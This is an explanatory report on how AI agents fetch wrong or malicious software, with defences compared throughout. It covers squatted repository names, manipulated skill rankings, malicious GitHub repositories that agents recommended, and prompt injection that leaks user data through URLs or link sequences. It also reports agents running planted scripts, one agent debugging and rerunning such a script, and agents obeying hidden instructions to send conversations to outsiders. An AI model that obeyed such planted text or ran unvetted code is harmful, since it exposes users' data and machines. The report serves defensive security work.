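Spira and colleagues found that ClawHub's ranking uses the description as well as the identifier. This puts skills with Chinese documentation at a disadvantage in English searches. Besides "Intelligent Stocks Screener", they tested "Earnings Review Agent" and "Financial Search Engine". In both cases, the researchers' own newly registered skills again came first, with scores about 2.9 and 2.3 times those of the runners-up. The genuine skill was missing from the top ten in all three cases.

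The search can go wrong here even without an attacker. If the researchers' lookalikes hadn't existed, the top results would have been other people's skills for similar purposes, and OpenClaw would presumably have installed one of those. However, the searches were all in English, and a user searching in Chinese might have found the genuine skills. Three examples are also too few to show how many of ClawHub's skills have this problem.

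Attackers can also manipulate rankings that depend on popularity. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let any attacker make a skill number one on ClawHub. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a catalogue of security incidents, dates the fix to 17 March 2026. The fix dealt with false download figures, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from writing a description to match a likely query.

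ClawHub told Spira and colleagues in May 2026 that it was considering a form of search-first rule. A request in ordinary language would lead to a search, then a check of the skill's details before installation. The check would be very important, because the search ranked a lookalike first in the three cases above.

### Malicious projects in ordinary search results

In the cases so far, the user has had a particular resource in mind. Users also ask assistants to find something suitable, such as a free tool for a certain job. No single identifier is correct then, so searching is the only sensible first step.

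A criminal operation has put malicious projects where such searches find them. *AgentBaiting* (2026), from the browser company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, created by about 6,600 accounts in a campaign known as FakeGit. More than 800 posed as skills or as tool servers, which are programs that connect an agent to an outside service such as a database or an email account. The operators created nearly 300 AI-themed repositories in April 2026, the most in any month.

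The repositories are copies of real projects or plausible fakes. Their README files contain instructions to download an archive and run what is inside. The archive contains malware that installs a second program, which steals passwords and active login sessions. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, which shows how far the files spread but not how many computers were infected.

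Island calls it AgentBaiting when an AI agent finds one of these repositories and passes on its instructions. Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude Code searched the web and opened two repositories, one genuine and one malicious. It recommended the genuine one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its README's instructions, which told the user to download a program and click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude Code inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

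Gemini and ChatGPT did worse on a request for a free tool server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT named the same one as the best place to start among three options. The repository had five stars on GitHub. Island's examples show that this can happen, but not how often, because Island gives no failure rates. The assistants in these tests only gave advice, so a person would still have had to run the program, but an agent allowed to use a terminal could run it itself.

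A search-first rule would have made no difference to Claude Code, which had searched without one. The repositories exist at real addresses, so a rule that allowed only addresses from search results would also have let them through.

Checking a second source might not help either. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious repositories on public registries of skills and tool servers, including LobeHub and Glama. Some of these sites had copied the attacker's README along with the download link, so an agent that compared two registries could mistake copies of the same text for independent confirmation. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* notes that another company, Straiker AI, had reported tool servers carrying the same malware earlier in the year, so a list of known threats could have caught some of them.

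Popularity would have exposed some of the copies. One had 63 stars, while the collection of Claude skills it imitated had more than 67,000. But the difference helps only if the agent sees both projects and compares them, and a genuine tool for a narrow purpose may also have few stars. Activity is even less reliable. A freeCodeCamp guide warns that malicious copies with steady automated updates can outrank an original that its author has stopped updating.

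### What an attacker has to do when agents search

Without a search, an attacker only needs to register an unclaimed name that the model is likely to produce. The real project may be far more popular, but that doesn't help because the agent never compares the two.

When an agent searches first, what it fetches depends on what the index contains and how the results are ranked. An attacker has to publish something that appears near the top, usually in competition with the real project. For a popular repository with a distinctive name, that is much harder than registering a free account name. Agents that searched for LibrePods nearly always found it.

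Searching first helps less when the search index has little about the real resource. A project published this morning may not be indexed yet. A skill documented in Chinese may rank below an English lookalike, and a request for any free Walmart tool has no well-known project to rank first. Wrong names can also end up in the index. By the time a researcher registered the made-up package name react-codeshift, for example, a web search for it would probably have returned pages with instructions to install it.

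The application maker can require the agent to search first, but it often doesn't run the index. For example, Cursor's maker can't correct ClawHub's rankings or remove FakeGit's repositories from GitHub. But it can choose which index the agent uses for each kind of resource and decide whether the agent may take the top result without asking when several projects fit the request.

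## Which addresses should an agent be allowed to open?

A search-first rule makes the agent search, but the model still writes the address that the application opens, so it can ignore the results and guess. An address-source rule prevents this by letting the application open an address only if it came from an approved place, such as the user's message or a search result. Other rules restrict the destination instead, allowing only certain sites.

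Companies built most of these rules to keep private data from leaking, and the protection against wrong downloads is a side effect. Some of the rules work well against invented identifiers, but others hardly help because the wrong repository is usually on the same site as the right one.

### Seven rules, from loosest to strictest

| The agent may open | What the rule stops | What it lets through | Ordinary tasks it breaks |
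|---|---|---|---|
| Any address | Nothing | Everything | None |
| Any address except those on a blocklist | Sites and projects that someone has already reported | New malicious ones, including freshly registered invented names | Few, apart from sites on the list by mistake |
| Addresses from the user, from search results or from links in pages it has read | Addresses that the model made up | Lookalikes in search results; bad links in documentation | Opening a well-known page from memory |
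| Addresses from the user or from search results only | Made-up addresses and links that an attacker planted in a page | Lookalikes in search results; a wrong address from the user | Following a link from a project's home page to its manual |
| Addresses already in a public index | Addresses that appear nowhere on the public web | Any page in the index, including malicious ones | Opening brand-new pages and documents shared by private link |
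| Addresses on allowlisted domains | Every other site, including invented domains | Every project on a shared site such as GitHub | Open-ended research |
| Stored copies only | Anything that appeared or changed after the copy | Malicious content that someone stored | Getting new releases and live data |

The order is approximate. A link that the user pastes from a private message satisfies the fourth rule but fails the fifth, while a famous page's address that the model produces correctly from memory satisfies the fifth but fails the fourth.

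A blocklist works only after someone has found the malicious resource. That is too late for a name registered yesterday, but a blocklist would cover malicious packages that have been removed and that models still recommend.

At the strict end, an organisation downloads a set of packages or pages, approves them and lets its agents use nothing else. A stored copy stays the same even if a stranger later takes over the owner's account. Ordinary caching doesn't give this protection. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, may return a saved copy of a page to save time, but it goes to the live site when it has none.

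### Anthropic's web_fetch rule

Anthropic offers developers a tool called web_fetch that lets its Claude models read web pages and PDF files. Since its launch in September 2025, the tool has had a rule that limits which addresses it can open based on where they came from.

The rule exists because an address can carry information to the site that receives it. Suppose an agent has read a user's private files and then opens a page where an attacker has planted instructions to add data from the files to the end of an address on the attacker's site and open it. If the agent complies, the site's log records the full address, so the attacker receives the data even if the agent's visible answer looks harmless. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* gives this risk as the reason Claude may not construct addresses itself.

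Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition from November 2026, lists three approved sources:

- the user's messages
- results from tools that the developer's own software runs
- results from earlier uses of web_fetch or of its companion, web_search

Claude cannot use web_fetch to open an address that appears only in its own output, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or in the output of most other tools that Anthropic runs, such as its code-execution tool. If Claude requests an address from outside the approved sources, web_fetch returns an error and Claude continues with the task.

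Like an address containing stolen data, an invented address fails this test because it hasn't appeared earlier in the conversation. The result doesn't depend on whether the address exists or how confident the model was, so web_fetch would still block librepods/librepods after a stranger had registered it.

Because of this rule, when a user names a page without giving its address and the search tool is on, Claude searches for the page and then opens a result. Without a search tool, the user generally has to provide the address.

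Some made-up or planted addresses can still get through. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted at the launch that a user message may contain text from an untrusted source. For example, if an application puts an incoming email in the user's message, every link in the email becomes an approved address.

Tools that repeat what the model wrote create another loophole. By default, web_fetch accepts addresses that appear in the results of the developer's own tools, and Anthropic warns that these results may quote Claude's text, for instance in an error message. If Claude tries to clone an invented repository through the developer's terminal tool, and the error message includes the address, web_fetch will then accept that address. Developers can prevent this with the url_sources setting, which can turn off any of the three sources or limit tool results to particular tools.

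Anthropic applies a stricter version in Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers. Since 7 October, the service's web_fetch tool has ignored addresses that appear only in terminal output, attached documents or files that the agent has read, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A developer who wants the agent to open such an address has to send it in a user message.

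No version of the rule checks whether the page is the one the user wanted, so a lookalike in the search results is an approved address.

### Links inside fetched pages

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes a gap that Ayush Paul found in the rule. Claude's chat application can draw on memories of a user's past conversations, and web_fetch would open any link in a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with many links and instructions that got Claude to follow the links in an order that spelled out private details, so Claude never had to write an address. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

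Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. The company has since stopped web_fetch in the chat application from following links in the pages it fetches.

The public documentation had listed earlier fetch results as an approved source of addresses from the start. The designers had blocked the obvious way to send data, writing it into an address. But if a page has 26 links, one for each letter, the site's owner can read a name from the series of links a model opens.

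Letting an agent follow links from fetched pages also affects software downloads. A README may link to a malicious file, and a manual may refer to a domain that a stranger has since registered. Without this permission, the agent can open these addresses only if it finds them in search results or gets them from the user, so it is less likely to download from them. But it also needs another search to get from a project's home page to its installation guide, even when the link is correct.

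Anthropic seems to have made the change only in the chat application. Its November developer documentation still allows links from fetched pages by default, as does the October version of the rule for Managed Agents. Developers can get close to the stricter chat rule by using url_sources to exclude web_fetch results but keep web_search results.

### OpenAI's public-index check

OpenAI aims to stop the same kind of leak by checking addresses against a record of the public web rather than against the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler, a program that visits public pages and records their addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the application looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent may load the page;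 otherwise, the application either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

OpenAI reasons that an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets if it was already public independently of the conversation. Checking addresses against the index also stops most invented ones, since they usually have no entry there.

Anthropic's rule is stronger than OpenAI's once a squatter has registered the invented name. If a stranger publishes a repository at librepods/librepods, the crawler may record it like any other page, and an agent under OpenAI's rule could then open it from memory. Under Anthropic's rule, the address would still have to appear in an approved source, such as a search result.

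OpenAI's rule is more convenient in other ways, because an agent can open a well-known page it remembers correctly, and it can follow links between established pages without a new search. The check would also have blocked links that a site generated for one visitor, though an attacker could still learn something from which indexed links an agent chose.

The main drawback is for pages outside the index, including new pages and documents shared by private link. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* adds that some websites ask the company not to catalogue them, and that ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to those sites.

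Asking the user to confirm a link is also poor protection against a wrong repository. The warning says that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this mechanism Safe Url and explains that the user may be shown the information that would be sent. OpenAI also uses it in its Atlas browser and Deep Research agent. A user can recognise their own home address in a link, but the link to librepods/librepods contains nothing private, and seeing it doesn't tell the user who owns the project.

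OpenAI limits its claim to leaks through the address. It does not promise that a page in the index is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

### Allowlists of sites

An allowlist of domains is easier to understand, and OpenAI considered one before choosing its index. It gives two reasons the list falls short. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces many false alarms on the open web, and people who see constant warnings learn to click through them.

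A fairly direct way to handle redirects is to check every address along the way. Since 20 October, Managed Agents has done this for web_fetch by requiring an address reached through a redirect to pass both the organisation's list and the individual agent's list. False alarms are a smaller problem for agents with narrow jobs. For example, an agent that answers questions from a company's own manuals may need only one domain.

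In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared such limits with instructions to the model. They built an agent around a small model, put secret data in its context and asked it to summarise a web page. The page's description contained an instruction to send the data elsewhere. Across 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89 per cent of the time, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. Defences in the prompt helped little, while allowlists and checks on redirects were considerably more effective.

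The 89 per cent figure comes from a single model with about seven billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to how often leading models would leak. An allowlist's advantage should carry over better to leading models, because the list works even when the model has obeyed the attacker.

Developers can easily misjudge what an entry covers. Anthropic's *Server tools* says that an entry for example.com in web_fetch also covers subdomains such as docs.example.com. In the network settings of Managed Agents, the same entry matches only that exact host, meaning the full site name in the address. An older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns about domains that contain letters from another alphabet. A Cyrillic letter can make a false domain look identical to a real one, which is especially dangerous when a person compiles or reviews the list by eye.

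### Downloads through the terminal

The web_fetch tool handles only text, web pages and PDFs, so a coding agent can use it to read a README but not to copy a whole repository or install a package. The agent does those things in the terminal, where git clones repositories, pip and npm install packages, and curl downloads almost anything.

Neither a search-first rule nor a rule about where addresses may come from covers programs such as git if only the web tool enforces it. If web_fetch blocks librepods/librepods, the agent can give the same address to git, which the coding assistants used in the experiments by Spira and colleagues.

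Inspecting the agent's commands helps, but a command doesn't always reveal where it will connect. It may run a script that contains the address, or install a package that brings in dozens of others. A firmer remedy is to control the network connection itself:

1. The application runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet.
2. The sandbox sends all outgoing requests to a proxy, a program outside it that passes requests on.
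3. The proxy compares the requested host with an allowlist and refuses the connection if the host isn't there.

The proxy applies the same list to every request, whether it comes from git, curl or a script the agent just wrote. The model can't change the list, because the proxy runs outside the sandbox.

Managed Agents offers network limits of this kind. A developer can leave a cloud environment's networking "unrestricted" or make it "limited", in which case the sandbox can reach the hosts listed in allowed_hosts. Separate settings give the sandbox access to package managers and tool servers.

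At first, the list did not cover the web tools, so an agent with a tightly restricted terminal could still read other sites through web_fetch. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic extended the list to the web tools in limited environments. There, web_fetch now refuses hosts outside the list, and web_search leaves out results from them. With an empty list, neither tool returns anything. This limit doesn't apply in unrestricted environments or in those that developers host themselves.

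The package-manager setting lets the sandbox install packages but does not give the web tools access to any hosts. Unless the developer also adds the registry's website to allowed_hosts, an agent may be able to install a package but not read the registry's page about it.

### Sites that host everyone's projects

Coding agents need GitHub and the package registries more than almost any other sites, so a developer will usually put them on the allowlist. But an entry for GitHub allows every repository there, and an entry for PyPI allows every package anyone has published. The proxy treats kavishdevar/librepods and librepods/librepods the same, because both are on github.com. If a stranger registers an owner name that models tend to invent, the GitHub entry lets the agent download from that stranger's account.

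A developer can't limit web_fetch to github.com/kavishdevar, because it compares only the domain and never matches an entry that includes a path. An ordinary proxy can see that git is contacting GitHub but not which repository it is requesting, because web traffic normally travels over HTTPS, which encrypts everything after the host name. A proxy can decrypt the traffic if the sandbox's programs trust its certificate, but then it also handles any passwords and access keys that they send.

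Anthropic's search tool does accept paths, so a developer could restrict web_search to github.com/kavishdevar and set web_fetch to open only addresses from search results. That would come close to an allowlist of owners, but only for reading pages. For packages, a company can run a private registry of approved packages and block the public one, which is in effect the stored-copies rule.

Shared services cause the same problem with data leaks. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could use Anthropic's own file service to get data out of Claude's code-running sandbox under its default network settings. The service was a trusted destination, but an attacker could have an account there too. The suggested fix was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would restrict the agent's access by account as well as by host.

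### Three requests under each rule

In the first of three test cases, a user asks for LibrePods by name, and the model makes up the address librepods/librepods, which a stranger has registered. In the second, the model makes up a web domain for a postal service's marketplace, and a criminal has registered that domain. In the third, the user pastes the correct address of a GitHub project that its developer published this morning. The table assumes the rule covers every way the agent can open an address, including the terminal.

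| Rule | Invented repository | Invented domain | Genuine new project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| All except a blocklist | Opens until someone reports it | Opens until someone reports it | Opens |
| User, search results or links in pages read | Fails unless a search result or page contains it | Fails unless a search result or page contains it | Opens |
| User or search results only | Fails unless a search returns it | Fails unless a search returns it | Opens |
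| Public index | Fails until the crawler records it | Fails until the crawler records it | Fails or needs confirmation until the crawler records it |
| Allowlist that includes GitHub | Opens | Fails | Opens |
| Stored copies only | Fails unless someone stored it | Fails unless someone stored it | Fails until someone stores it |

Only the two address-source rules allow the new project and block both the invented domain and the invented repository, at least until a search or a page returns them. Coding agents often don't get this protection, because a rule on the web tool doesn't cover git. The network allowlist does cover git, but it allows the invented repository. So an agent with both controls is well protected against invented domains but poorly protected against invented repositories.

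An application maker could close this gap by blocking the sandbox's access to GitHub and providing a separate clone tool. To get a repository, the agent would pass the address to the tool, which would download the repository only if the address had come from the user or a search result. Packages would be harder to handle this way because one package often depends on many others, whose names appear in neither the user's request nor the search results. The tool would therefore also have to accept names from each package's list of dependencies.

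The new project is harder to handle if the user gives only its name. Under an address-source rule, the agent has no address it may open until a search index includes the project. The agent can ask the user for a link. Someone who has just read the developer's announcement can easily supply one, but someone who heard the name from a colleague will have to search for it and may pick a lookalike.

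## Can a wrong resource be caught before its code runs?

Even strict rules about addresses let a lookalike through if a search returns it or the user supplies it. Other checks can stop the wrong code from running. The software that runs the model can keep it from writing a package name that isn't on a registry's list. Before installation, a tool can check the package's history, and the installer can reject very recent releases or altered files. After the download, the user can refuse permission to run the code, or a sandbox can contain it.

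The checks on names work well while the wrong name is unregistered and the main danger is that someone will register it later, but much less well once an attacker has done so.

### Restricting what the model can write

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a system that keeps a model from recommending a Python package that isn't on PyPI. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. PackMonitor changes the scores while the model is writing a package name:

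1. In advance, it compiles PyPI's list of names (706,618 at the time of the experiments) into a finite automaton, which works like a map. Each character leads from one point on the map to the next, and some points mark the end of a complete name.
2. As the model writes, PackMonitor watches for a "pip install" command inside a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
3. When the model starts a package name after that command, PackMonitor follows the name across the map. At each step it works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name.
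4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The model can end the name only at a point where a listed name is complete.

If s is the current point on the map and A(s) is the set of permitted tokens, the original score ℓ(v) of a token v becomes

ℓ′(v) = ℓ(v) if v is in A(s), and −∞ otherwise.

The probability of choosing v is then exp(ℓ′(v)) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ′(u)) over all tokens u. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the model can't choose a forbidden token, however high the token's original logit was.

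Liu and colleagues tested five downloadable models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 rounds per model with a testing tool in which another model writes requests designed to draw out invented package names. The table shows the share of recommended packages that didn't exist.

| Model | No defence | Real package names added to the prompt | Model rechecks its own answer | PackMonitor |
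|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% |

The design guarantees the zeros as long as the list is accurate and PackMonitor recognises every install command. With PackMonitor, answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7 to 28 per cent.

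Retraining the models on examples without invented names was less effective than PackMonitor and did more harm. In a separate comparison, retraining cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the model's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent. PackMonitor left every model's HumanEval score unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm. HumanEval's short exercises seldom call for an install command, so PackMonitor would rarely have had anything to restrict.

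A rate of zero means that every recommended package existed, not that it was the right one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends "google-protobuf" for Protocol Buffers, Google's data format, when the real package is called "protobuf". By the time PackMonitor blocks a token, the model may already have written "google-", and PackMonitor has no step for deleting it. The model then has to finish with a listed name that starts with "google-". A command that would have failed harmlessly could therefore install a real but unrelated package. The experiments didn't measure how often this happens.

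PackMonitor also doesn't protect against squatted names, because registering a name puts it on the list. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly to include new packages, but each refresh also adds any new squats. A company could avoid this by replacing PyPI's list with its own list of approved packages, which PackMonitor allows.

The tests covered only "pip install" commands in chat answers. A coding agent may write the package name into requirements.txt, a file that lists the packages a project needs, and PackMonitor doesn't yet monitor such files. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's scores at every step. A company that runs its own model has that access, but an application developer that rents a commercial model generally doesn't, so the model vendor would have to add the restriction.

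Doing the same for GitHub would be harder still. The list would have to cover hundreds of millions of repositories and would be out of date within minutes. The longest list that Liu and colleagues timed had 3 million names. A GitHub address also begins with the owner, which the model has to guess. If the model started writing a made-up owner, the list would force it to complete the name of some real account and then pick a real repository in that account. Even a short list of repositories named librepods would include other users' copies, as well as librepods/librepods once a stranger had registered it.

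### Checking that a package exists

A simpler check is to look up the package's name on the registry before installing it. PyPI returns an error for a name that nobody has registered. But pip gets the same error when it tries to install the package, so checking just before installation mostly prevents installations that would have failed anyway.

An existence check is more useful earlier, when an agent writes a name into code or documentation that other people will use. A check then could have kept the made-up name react-codeshift from spreading to other projects, so registering it later would have affected nobody.

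Once someone has registered the wrong name, an existence check approves it. For example, Python programs load tabula-py, a package that extracts tables from PDF files, with the line "import tabula". A model trained on many examples of that line may recommend installing "tabula". PyPI has a different package under that name, so the check passes and the user gets the wrong software. Raj and Sahu found four such recommendations in their tests of small models. They classed tabula as a suspicious lookalike but didn't examine its contents, so it may well be harmless.

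A table of known import names can prevent some of these errors. Raj and Sahu's detector has a table of 24 import names and their matching packages, such as cv2 and opencv-python, but consults it only if PyPI doesn't recognise the name. If it checked the table first, an attacker could register a package called cv2, and the detector would approve it because of opencv-python's good record. An application could also correct the install command, replacing "tabula" with "tabula-py" before the installer runs. The user would then get the right package, but only for names already in the table.

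An attacker may also have planted the wrong name. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) and *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) show that a malicious skill or shared file of coding rules can steer an agent to a package the attacker has chosen.

### Checking age, popularity and publisher

Even if a name is registered, its package may look suspicious. A squatted package is often new, with few downloads and an unknown publisher, while a well-known project usually has a long record. A tool can check for these signs before installing the package.

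Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package, including the form of its name and the number of its maintainers. They then compared it with a rule short enough to fit on one line, which flags a package if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub. They scored both with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of bad packages flagged):

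F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. The one-line rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98, so the eight other features added nothing measurable. But the test sets had only 2 to 12 bad packages for each model. Both methods are also easy to fool in principle, since an attacker can add a GitHub link to a package's page. Raj and Sahu didn't test attackers who try to make their packages look legitimate.

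*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that attaches a probability to each warning instead of giving a yes or no. If a name isn't on PyPI, the detector gives it about a 98 per cent probability of being a bad import. If the name is on PyPI, the detector checks whether someone registered the package within the past 180 days and, if so, looks for a further sign, such as a blank author field, a summary of one word or less, or only a single release. A new package with a blank author field gets a probability of 30 per cent.

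That 30 per cent is the researchers' starting estimate, not a measurement. They gave it little weight so that it would change quickly as people checked the flagged packages. It counts the same as having already found 3 bad packages among 10 checked. If reviewers found the next 20 flagged packages harmless, the estimate would fall to 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. Of these, 1,134 came from realistic programming tasks and contained no invented packages, after allowing for import names that differ from the package name, such as cv2. All the invented names were in the other 600 pieces, which came from prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. Because invented packages are so rare in ordinary work, even a fairly accurate detector could produce more false alarms than real catches.

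The checks on registered packages added ten warnings, all about two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. The prompts had named both, and several models had simply used them. Hillah and colleagues don't accuse either package of being malicious, and say both may be legitimate young projects. The extra warnings lowered precision from 95.6 to 91.5 per cent, while recall stayed at 88.1 per cent. But the scoring treated every package on PyPI as genuine, so the ten warnings counted as false alarms by definition. The test therefore can't show whether the extra checks would catch a real squat.

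The detector gives these packages a low probability, so it is better to request a review than to block them automatically. A build system that blocked only packages above 50 per cent would still install both. A person could review them first, but an agent working without supervision would need another way to decide.

#### False alarms for new projects

Genuine new projects also have short histories. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to flag legitimate packages for months after publication, because a new package has few of the signs of legitimacy it uses. Missing data also causes some errors. PyPI's public interface usually doesn't show how many maintainers a package has, so an ordinary small project can appear to have none.

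Models also have the least information about new projects. Of the ten recent repositories in the study by Spira and colleagues, four dated from late November or December 2025. In April 2026, a rule that flagged any repository less than 180 days old would have flagged all four, although they were popular enough to appear on GitHub's trending page.

Popularity would distinguish these four projects from a squat better than age does. But as with FakeGit's copies, it helps only if the real project is already popular and the agent compares it with the squat.

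#### After a warning

An application also needs a way to respond to a warning. Raj and Sahu had the model try again, then passed the remaining failures to a larger model. In 186 of 300 cases, the first answer contained no flagged package. A second attempt fixed 28 of the other 114. The larger model fixed 14 of the 85 cases it received, and 72 of the 300 still had no clean answer.

Both models were from Meta's Llama family and often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a second model from another developer, though they didn't test this. It may not be enough, because leading models from different companies also invented many of the same package names. Looking the project up, or asking the user for its address, would bring in information that neither model has.

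### Settings in the installer

Package installers have settings that can limit the damage from a bad package. Most were designed to counter attackers who take over a genuine package or publish a malicious update to it. They do less to stop an agent from choosing the wrong package.

A **waiting period** makes the installer ignore releases until they reach a set age, such as three days or a week. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a setting for this called minimumReleaseAge. The delay gives researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. It works well against a malicious update to a popular package, because many people examine such packages. A squatted package may have no users until an agent installs it, so its malware can go unnoticed for longer than the waiting period.

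An attacker who registers a package name that models invent can also wait out a week-long waiting period, because models tend to keep inventing the same names for months. The waiting period is more of an obstacle when the target is a project that has only just become popular, but then it also blocks the genuine project's first release.

**Disabling install scripts** stops a package from running its own code during installation. In npm, the setting is called ignore-scripts. Python's pip has an option to accept only prebuilt packages, which it unpacks without running their code. But an agent usually installs a package to use it, and the package's code runs as soon as a program loads it. These settings therefore help only if someone or something inspects the package between installation and loading. They also break some genuine packages that use scripts to build parts of themselves.

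**Pinning** means recording the exact version of each package, usually in the project's lockfile. Later installations use that version even if a newer one exists. Many lockfiles also contain a **hash** of each package, a short string calculated from the contents of its files. If anyone changes the files, the hash no longer matches. In hash-checking mode, pip installs only packages with a matching hash.

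A matching hash proves that the bytes are unchanged, but not that they belong to the project the user meant. If an agent picks a squatted package the first time, the lockfile records that package's name, version and hash, so every later check succeeds. When a colleague sets up the same project, the installer fetches the squatted package again.

Checking a hash would expose the wrong package only if the hash came from the right project. The user could copy it from the project's official site, for example, but someone who has found that site could copy the install command too.

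Hashes are much more useful once someone has chosen the right resource. If a developer abandons an account name and a stranger takes it over, an installer with a recorded hash will reject the stranger's altered files, even though the address is the same. Similarly, the version-control program git identifies each saved version of a repository, or commit, by a hash, so a team can record the commit it has reviewed and use only that one. But a user who types "clone librepods" for the first time has no recorded commit to compare against.

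### What agents did after a wrong download

If the earlier checks fail, the agent might still notice a problem in the files. Spira and colleagues tested this with a harmful script described in the README as a routine set-up check. The table shows how many downloads were followed by the assistant running the script.

| Assistant | Model | Ran the planted script |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 7 downloads |
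| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 9 of 11 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 7 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 6 of 17 |

Together, the assistants ran the script after 44 of 72 wrong downloads (61 per cent). The other 28 shouldn't count as successful defences, since no assistant refused because of what the files contained. One agent fixed a programming error in a planted script and reran it until it worked.

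The researchers tested skills separately. They installed a skill altered to include hidden code on their own machine and asked the assistant to use it. The code handed control of the terminal to someone else. Four combinations of assistant and model ran it in all ten trials, while OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex ran it in four of ten. According to Spira and colleagues, this was the only model that read the skill's scripts in full before running them, and it sometimes refused to continue.

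Reading the code first seems to help, but it is far from reliable. With only ten trials, the true rate for GPT-5.4 Codex could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. When the skill instead contained written instructions to send the conversation to an outsider, all five combinations, including OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, followed them every time.

When an agent inspects a file, it may read text that an attacker wrote to influence it. A separate scanner without access to the user's files or terminal would be safer, because an attacker who fooled it would gain only a false approval. The scanner could still miss malicious code that, like the planted scripts, resembles ordinary set-up code.

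### Approval by the user

An application can ask the user before it downloads a resource or runs a command. Spira and colleagues consider this increasingly impractical, because people already use agents widely and agents are becoming more autonomous. A user who has to approve every step loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

That is an argument about how people will use agents. The study didn't measure how often users would have approved the wrong download, so it doesn't show that approval fails. Still, few users can spot a wrong owner, and a request to run a set-up script looks normal to someone who has just asked how to start the program.

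The application could help the user decide by showing more than the command. Before cloning librepods/librepods, it could tell the user that the account is a week old and that another project called LibrePods has 25,000 stars. A user can act on this information without knowing the owner's name. Cline's developers told Spira and colleagues in March 2026 that they would consider displaying warnings or adding other safeguards.

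It also makes sense for the application to ask the user about the choice of resource, not just about each later command. One clear question before an unfamiliar download interrupts the user less than a dozen requests to run scripts, and it comes before the attacker's text has reached the model. The application could skip the question when the user has typed the full address or has used the project before. For an agent running unsupervised overnight, it could leave the download pending until someone returns, although any work that depends on it would also have to wait.

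### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage even if nobody recognises the wrong resource. The application runs the agent in a container or virtual machine, which has its own files and limited access to the rest of the computer, so malicious code can damage only what is inside.

NanoClaw, an assistant related to OpenClaw, works this way. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, it ran the planted code in all ten trials. Its developers replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the code never escaped the container. They also said they designed NanoClaw on the assumption that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all the data it can reach.

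The protection therefore depends on what the user puts in the container. If it holds only a new, empty project, an attacker gets very little. But a personal assistant needs access to messages and files to be useful, and a coding agent may need passwords or access keys to publish its work. The planted instructions to leak the conversation succeeded inside NanoClaw's container in all ten trials. Limiting which sites the container can contact makes such leaks harder, and giving keys narrow permissions and short lifetimes makes them less useful if stolen.

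Isolation also doesn't correct the agent's wrong choice. An agent may build a program around a squatted package inside a container, and the developer may then copy the program to a company server, where the package runs with whatever access the server gives it. A container deleted after each task protects the user's computer well, but the lockfile the agent added to the project still names the wrong package.

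## Would globally unique names remove the ambiguity?

An agent has to guess who owns LibrePods because GitHub lets any number of accounts have a repository called librepods. If only one repository on the whole site could have that name, nobody could put a copy at librepods/librepods and wait for agents to fetch it. Spira and colleagues suggest that registries adopt this rule. It would have stopped their experiment with LibrePods, but ClawHub's identifiers are already unique, and agents still made mistakes there in most trials.

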